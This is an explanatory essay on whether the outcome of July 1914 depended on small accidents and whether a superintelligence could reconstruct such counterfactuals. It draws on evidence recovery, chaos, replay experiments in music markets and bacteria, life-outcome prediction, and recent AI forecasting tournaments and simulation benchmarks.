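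In *Adrian Currie's "Rock, Bone, and Ruin"*, a reviewer on the philosophy blog Extinct doubts that Currie refutes one of the reasons for pessimism he lists, that much information about the past has degraded or disappeared. Currie compares evidence to the ripples from a pebble thrown into a pond, which an observer photographs at intervals. The reviewer replies that normally nobody takes photographs, so the pebble may still be lying on the bottom, but the ripples are gone. A bubble that bursts on the surface may leave nothing at all. We also can't tell how much events that leave no trace mattered, so the reviewer thinks we should be neither optimistic nor pessimistic about the past in general.

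### Scrolls, inscriptions and bones

Recent work on ancient texts shows both ways of learning more from old remains. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum into lumps of charcoal that tend to crumble when unrolled. Researchers now scan the closed scrolls with X-rays, separate the layers on a computer, and use neural networks to detect ink that is almost invisible in the scans. In early 2024 the Vesuvius Challenge, a public competition, awarded $700,000 to three students who had recovered more than 2,000 Greek letters, about 5% of one scroll.

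The winners' neural network looked for ink in small patches of papyrus without knowing Greek. A network that knew the language might have invented plausible words. Specialists in papyri then examined the results, and other teams' images showed much of the same text. In 2025 two groups independently read the title of another scroll, *On Vices* by the philosopher Philodemus.

Aeneas, a neural network that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, suggests missing words, dates and places of origin for damaged Latin inscriptions by comparing them with similar ones. Its developers trained it on about 176,000 inscriptions, then tested it on others with parts of the text hidden. For gaps of up to ten letters, the correct text was among its first 20 suggestions 73% of the time. It chose the correct Roman province out of 62 possible ones 72% of the time, and its dates were on average about 13 years from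 the ranges that historians had given.

The X-ray scans add to the surviving evidence scholars can use, because they detect ink that nobody could see before. Aeneas mostly makes better use of inscriptions scholars had already published. Its 20 suggestions are a little like samples from a posterior distribution. They are most useful for formulas that masons carved repeatedly, as on tombstones. If the lost part of a broken stone held text unlike any other inscription, comparison with other stones is unlikely to restore it.

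Ancient DNA has extended the record much further back. DNA breaks down roughly exponentially. In 2012, researchers studying 158 bones of moa, extinct giant birds of New Zealand, estimated that half of the DNA fragments of a certain length break every 521 years. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand would survive for 5,210 years. But cold slows the decay, and shorter fragments last longer. In 2022, scientists reported DNA about two million years old from frozen sediment in northern Greenland. It included DNA from mastodons, elephant-like animals not previously known to have lived there. The scientists looked for chemical damage that builds up in DNA over time to rule out modern contamination.

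DNA can also correct interpretations that seemed obvious. At Pompeii, archaeologists had long thought that the plaster casts of an adult with a gold bracelet and a child showed a mother and her child. In 2024, researchers who recovered DNA from the remains reported that the adult was male and not related to the child. But they could not learn from the DNA why the two were together or what the two said to each other.

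Similar surprises could turn up for July 1914. Blotting paper might preserve a mirror image of a note one official wrote after the conversation, or a writing pad might hold the impression of a page he tore off and burned. Either might give a superintelligence the gist of what the two men said and even a few of their phrases, but not the words they never wrote down.

Historians can answer the question about rival alliances despite much more damage to the evidence, because errors about single cases partly cancel out. If records wrongly report whether a crisis led to war in 10% of cases, and the true frequency of war is 30%, the records will show war in about 34% of crises. A historian who knows the error rate can work back from 34% to 30%. Estimating the frequency with a standard error of five percentage points would take about 84 independent crises with perfect records, and about 140 with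 records that are wrong 10% of the time. If each record were the last of ten successive copies, each made with a 10% error rate, it would take about 8,700 crises, far more than the number between rival alliances in recorded history.

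## How far historical outcomes depend on small causes

On the morning of 28 June 1914, a conspirator's bomb missed Archduke Franz Ferdinand's car. Later his driver took a wrong turning and stopped a few feet from another conspirator, who shot the archduke. If the driver had known the route, Franz Ferdinand would probably have left Sarajevo alive. The three positions differ partly over how much accidents like this matter to the history of a continent.

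If the war had a few broad causes, such as firm alliances, growing armies and a common belief that war was coming, some other accident would have set it off a little later, and a superintelligence could work this out from the broad causes alone. But if the war depended on details like the driver's mistake, two versions of Europe with the same alliances and armies could have had quite different futures. A superintelligence could then give only a probability that war would have come by 1920. Estimating it might take many detailed runs, such as the 10,000 that gave a standard error of half a percentage point in the earlier example. It would also take evidence about the details, most of which nobody wrote down.

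### An electron at the edge of the universe

A system is chaotic if it follows fixed laws but small differences in its starting state grow until they completely change its exact course. *The Structure of Opacity* describes an extreme example from the physicist Michael Berry. A prediction of the paths of molecules in a box of gas would fail after about 50 collisions if it left out the gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe. Hammett, a plasma physicist, cites a textbook exercise where the figure is about 60.

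The electron matters because collisions magnify errors. If a molecule strikes another slightly off the expected point, it leaves at a slightly different angle and drifts further from its expected path until it hits something else. In ordinary air, a molecule travels roughly 200 times its own width between collisions, so each collision multiplies the error by about 200. Fifty collisions take less than a hundred-millionth of a second and multiply the error by 200^50, or about 10^115.

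Better measurements extend predictions very little. *The Structure of Opacity* gives the example of perfect billiard balls, where any error in predicting their paths grows tenfold at each collision. If we know the angle of the first shot to one part in 10^100, we can predict about 100 collisions. A superintelligence with instruments ten billion times as precise could predict about ten more. In practice, according to Berry, the gravity of people standing near the table makes the balls unpredictable after six or seven collisions.

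None of this affects the pressure of the gas, because pressure is an average over an enormous number of collisions. A chaotic system can have averages that are easy to predict, and sometimes we can prove what they are. One example starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, we get 0.84, 0.5376, and then about 0.994. The gap between two nearby starting numbers roughly doubles at each step, so an error of one part in a billion makes a forecast useless after about 30 steps. Yet for almost every starting number, exactly one third of the numbers in the sequence are below 0.25 in the long run, and mathematicians can prove this without computing the sequence.

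Hammett makes the same point about the weather. Butterflies flapping their wings can make it rain in New York on six days in July instead of seven, or on the 28th instead of the 30th, but they can't make it snow that month.

If Levy is right that German leaders would have found another pretext, Franz Ferdinand's survival would have changed only the date of the First World War. But Lebow argues that the danger would soon have passed, in which case a delay could have prevented the war altogether. So the existence of chaos isn't enough to establish how contingent the war was. We also need to know how long the dangerous conditions would have lasted, which depends on broad causes.

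### The same songs in eight worlds

Historians see only one outcome of each crisis, but sociologists have run small histories several times. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, describes a 2006 experiment called Music Lab. Its 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could visit a website to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

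Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers used this group's downloads as their measure of a song's quality. They randomly assigned the other visitors to one of eight "worlds", where visitors could also see how many times earlier visitors in the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero. In one version of the experiment, the songs appeared in a random arrangement. In another, the most downloaded songs were at the top of the list, which made other people's choices more prominent.

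In both versions, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less popular in all eight worlds than in the group that couldn't see the counts. Which songs became popular also varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. Both effects were larger when the list put the most popular songs first. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

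Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the participants would not be enough to remove this unpredictability. That is right if it means knowing what the participants were like as a group, since random assignment made the groups alike. Someone who knew each visitor's tastes and the order in which they arrived might have predicted the result in each world, but an explanation by broad causes leaves out that kind of detail.

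A simple mathematical model shows how small causes can have lasting effects. A bag contains one red ball and one black ball. We draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. After 100 draws, every number of red draws from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If we continue, the share of red balls settles down, but at a different value each time we start again. Somebody who watched only one run might conclude that the share always settles at the value they saw.

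The bag also shows that we can understand an outcome that depends on small accidents without simulating it. We can't predict the share of red in a particular run, but a short proof gives the probability of every possible share. Dependence on small accidents makes simulation necessary only where nobody can find such a proof or formula.

European governments watched one another too, and Russia's decision to mobilise changed what Germany did next. The July crisis was otherwise very different from the website experiment, because a few dozen people made the important decisions, and they could negotiate and tried to work out what the others would do. Salganik and colleagues also list some differences between their experiment and real markets, and they expect social influence to be stronger where there is advertising and press attention.

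Their results support Lebow's worry about hindsight. In any one world, the visitors seem to agree about which songs are good, so the winners seem obvious. Only a comparison with the other worlds shows how easily different songs could have won.

### Bacteria from the freezer

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if we could "replay life's tape" by returning to the distant past and letting evolution run again. Blount (2017) explains in *Replaying Evolution* that Gould expected each replay to produce a different living world, because the same chance events were very unlikely to recur.

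Biologists can do this with bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, his laboratory moves each population into fresh sugary broth every day. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later. The broth contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present.

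After about 15 years, bacteria in one of the populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that after 30 years no other population had done so. The ability probably required either a single extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time in any population, or a more ordinary mutation that worked only in bacteria that already carried certain others.

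In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008), Blount, Borland and Lenski tested these explanations by restarting the population from samples frozen at different times. If a single rare mutation was enough, early and late samples should have been about equally likely to produce citrate-eaters. They found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among another 9 trillion descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate-eaters significantly more often, though most of these replays failed too. The researchers concluded that some earlier mutation had made the ability easier to evolve by generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before citrate-eaters first appeared. The Scientist's *Evolution loves history* quotes Lenski calling this "perhaps the most rigorous, clear-cut demonstration" of historical contingency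 in evolution.

If historians could do the same with Europe, restarting it many times from 1905, 1912 and the morning of 28 June 1914 and counting how often a general war followed from each date, they could find out when the war became likely. They might learn that the assassination mattered only because of something that had happened years before. But Lenski's team thawed real bacteria, with every mutation in place, including those nobody had noticed. No such copy of Europe in 1912 exists, so a simulator would have to reconstruct it from documents and might leave out whatever had made the difference.

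The same experiment also produced evidence of repeatability, since all twelve populations became better at growing on glucose. *Evolution* argues that evolution is predictable, and notes that two very different groups of microbes independently evolved a rotating motor to swim with. Natural selection repeatedly leads unrelated species to similar solutions, much as competition led the European powers of 1914 to plan for mobilisation by rail. Accidents may therefore matter more for some features than for others. In the bacteria, they affected whether a population evolved the ability to eat citrate but had little effect on whether it came to grow faster.

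### Six years in a child's life

Another way to study contingency is to test how well people's lives can be predicted. A long-running American study has followed several thousand families who had a child around 2000. For the Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020, teams of researchers received most of the data up to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 160 teams took part.

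To predict grades, the entrants had 12,942 pieces of information about each child and the actual grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The organisers tested the predictions on other children, using a score that is 0 for always guessing the average grade and 1 for always being right. The best score for grades was 0.19, so the typical error of the best prediction was only about 10% smaller than that of always guessing the average (√(1 − 0.19) = 0.9).

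Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They divide the error in a prediction into two parts. If Y is a child's grade, X is what the survey recorded about the child, and f(X) is the prediction, then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y|X])²]

The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which comes from children with identical survey answers getting different grades. The second is the learning error, which comes from the prediction differing from the average grade of such children. Suppose two children have the same survey answers, and one gets a grade of 2.0 and the other 4.0. The best possible prediction for both is 3.0, which gives an irreducible error of 1. Predicting 3.5 instead adds a learning error of 0.25.

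A superintelligence could probably reduce the learning error a great deal. Even an expert who narrowed the data to 1,000 pieces of information, and considered only the effects of single pieces and pairs, would have 500,500 numbers to estimate from 2,121 children. A better reasoner might know which of those numbers to ignore. But it couldn't reduce the irreducible error, which is fixed only for a given set of facts, without learning more about the children.

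The interviews showed what kinds of facts were missing. One girl, whom the researchers call Bella, had a happy childhood in a stable family. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. A boy called Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75, because he spent that term doing online school in the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement. These events happened after the survey at age nine, so even a better survey at that age could not have included them. In other cases, the survey missed facts that already existed. One girl did better than expected partly because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning.

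Lundberg and colleagues don't estimate how much of the error was irreducible, so the low scores don't show how close the best algorithm came to the limit. Different information might have helped. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted some later outcomes about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments.

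Unlike these forecasters, a historian explaining Bella's grades can look back and find out that her father died. But to say how she would have done if he had lived, the historian must predict years of events that never took place. The Sarajevo question requires the same kind of prediction over about the same length of time, the six years from 1914 to 1920. It might still be easier to answer. Lundberg and colleagues note that researchers can estimate a group's average well even when they can't predict individual outcomes, and a war between alliances depends partly on things that change slowly, such as the size of armies.

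### Cables and the Ideal Chronicler

People may not know which events of their own time will later be considered important. *Predicting history*, a 2019 paper by Joseph Risi, Duncan Watts and colleagues, examined nearly two million cables that American diplomats sent in the 1970s. It compared signs of how important each cable seemed at the time, such as its level of secrecy and urgency, with whether government historians later included it in the official published record of American foreign policy. The researchers also trained computer models to predict the historians' choices.

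Both the diplomats' view at the time and the models poorly predicted which cables historians later chose. The models found some of those cables, but they missed many others and picked out many that historians ignored.

Historic cables are hard to pick out partly because so few cables prove historic. Suppose one in 1,000 does, and a very good reader picks out 90% of these and wrongly picks out 1% of the rest. From a million cables, the reader will choose 900 historic ones and 9,990 others, so more than 90% of the choices will be wrong.

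The study shows how hard it is to recognise significance in advance, but it is only weak evidence that small causes have large effects. A cable might have seemed dull because its effects depended on later accidents, or because the diplomats who read it were busy. The study also measures the judgement of official historians, who may have overlooked cables that changed a great deal. The diplomats' main handicap was not knowing what would happen next, and a superintelligence asked about 1914 would know.

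The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in the 1960s that part of this difficulty is logical. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, including what goes on in people's minds, and instantly writes it down. The Ideal Chronicler still couldn't write in 1618 that the Thirty Years War had begun, because the war's length depended on events that hadn't happened yet. Danto called such statements narrative sentences. They describe an event by referring to a later one, and historians use them all the time.

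On 28 June 1914, the Ideal Chronicler could write that a man had shot the archduke and describe the man's thoughts as he fired, but couldn't truthfully add that the shots had led to a world war. An ancestor simulation that had reached that evening would have the same limitation. Its operators would have to run it for several more weeks to see that the shots mattered, unless they already knew what followed.

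Danto's argument is about describing events, and it would hold even if everything that happened were inevitable. The Ideal Chronicler's finished book, like any complete archive, would not show whether the war depended on the assassination.

### Machines in forecasting tournaments

If accidents decide most large events, even a superintelligence should be only a little better than people at predicting them. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially humans working in teams with simple software. They thought forecasting such events involves a great deal of irreducible error, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy.

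AI forecasters have improved quickly since then. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares teams of AI systems with a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros. *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 99 questions from early 2026 and uses a score based on 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the AI team and the human team gave to what happened. The AI team averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in early 2026. If the humans gave the correct answer a 60% probability, these scores correspond to about 49% and 59% for the AI team. The 2026 difference was small enough to be luck, though Pros took nine of the top ten places when all forecasters competed individually.

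Metaculus (2026) announced this series of tests in February and projected that AI systems would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that, on a different test, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

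*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, published in Hindustan Times, reports that on 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants predicted things such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

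All these results warrant caution. Superforecasters last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute estimated statistically how they would have done on later ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this comparison with a "frozen human baseline", although Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and entrants see the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly done better than repeating that price.

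The human entrants in the Metaculus Cup may not have been the world's best forecasters either, and the questions covered only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes such tournaments as closer to exhibitions than to strict tests. Its author works with an AI forecasting company.

The results so far show AI forecasters drawing level with good human ones, but not taking the large lead that would refute Narayanan and Kapoor. The machines might be passing the human level on their way to something much better, or both might be near the limit of what anyone can predict. The Hindustan Times article compares this limit to the one in weather forecasting, where forecasts become little better than chance about 15 days ahead. The next few years of tournaments should help to decide between the two explanations. If AI systems keep improving and then stop, we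 will have a better idea of where the limit for human affairs lies, but if they keep going, some of what we now put down to accident will turn out to have been predictable.

### Questions that never resolve

Even excellent forecasting would be only indirect evidence that a system could answer the Sarajevo question. A tournament can score a forecast because the event eventually happens or doesn't, but we will never observe what would have followed the archduke's safe return from Sarajevo.

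A forecaster who predicts real events well can still be wrong about what would have happened if events had gone differently. In the earlier example, the "waiting" and "pretext" models of Europe gave the real crises from 1905 to 1914 exactly the same probability, so forecasters who used them would have had the same score. But if the assassination had failed, the probability of a war was 39% in the "waiting" model and 66% in the "pretext" model.

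Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens, from causal forecasts, which estimate what difference the other event makes. People easily confuse the two. For example, if a party is more likely to win elections when the economy is already failing, a bad economy will often follow its victories even if the party did no harm.

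The same confusion could lead to a wrong answer about 1914. Suppose war follows in 40% of tense years and 5% of calm ones, whether or not anyone is assassinated, but assassins strike mostly in tense years. If 90% of the years without an assassination are calm, war follows in 8.5% of those years (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%). A forecaster who used this frequency would conclude that war would have been very unlikely without the assassination. But 1914 was a tense year, so in this invented case the probability of war without the assassination is 40%.

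According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. One proposed remedy is to have an AI system forecast every combination of the relevant circumstances, then compare combinations that differ only in the cause under study. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast but not for a machine. Nobody has published a study of how well this works.

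To test such methods, researchers need a world they can run more than once. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, had this problem when it ran FOCUS, a programme that tried to improve answers to questions about how history would have gone if somebody had acted differently. IARPA's *Intelligence Value* explains that, because nobody can re-run history, hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations instead. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* describes how Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists who study forecasting, checked such predictions against simulated games.

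*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests AI systems' predictions using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. The AI system reads a report on a game at turn 60 and predicts what will happen up to 210 turns later. To create a counterfactual, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and play on. They can then score a prediction about the altered history like any other.

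The results so far are modest. Lee and colleagues use a version of the Brier score on which 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always answering 50% gets 0.25. On ordinary yes-or-no questions, nine models averaged 0.205 when predicting 30 turns ahead and 0.264 at 210 turns, which is slightly worse than always answering 50%. On questions about a change of government to a republic, one model, Opus 4.5, scored 0.360, compared with about 0.17 without the change. Lee and colleagues describe these counterfactual tests as demonstrations, not as a full measurement.

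They also suggest restarting the same game many times with different random numbers and comparing each forecast with how often the event happens. This would show how much an outcome in Freeciv depends on chance, as the eight worlds of Music Lab did for songs. A system that did well on thousands of such forecasts would deserve more trust on the question about Sarajevo. But the computer players in Freeciv follow fixed rules, and a system could learn to predict them very well without learning how the German government would have behaved in a quiet 1915.
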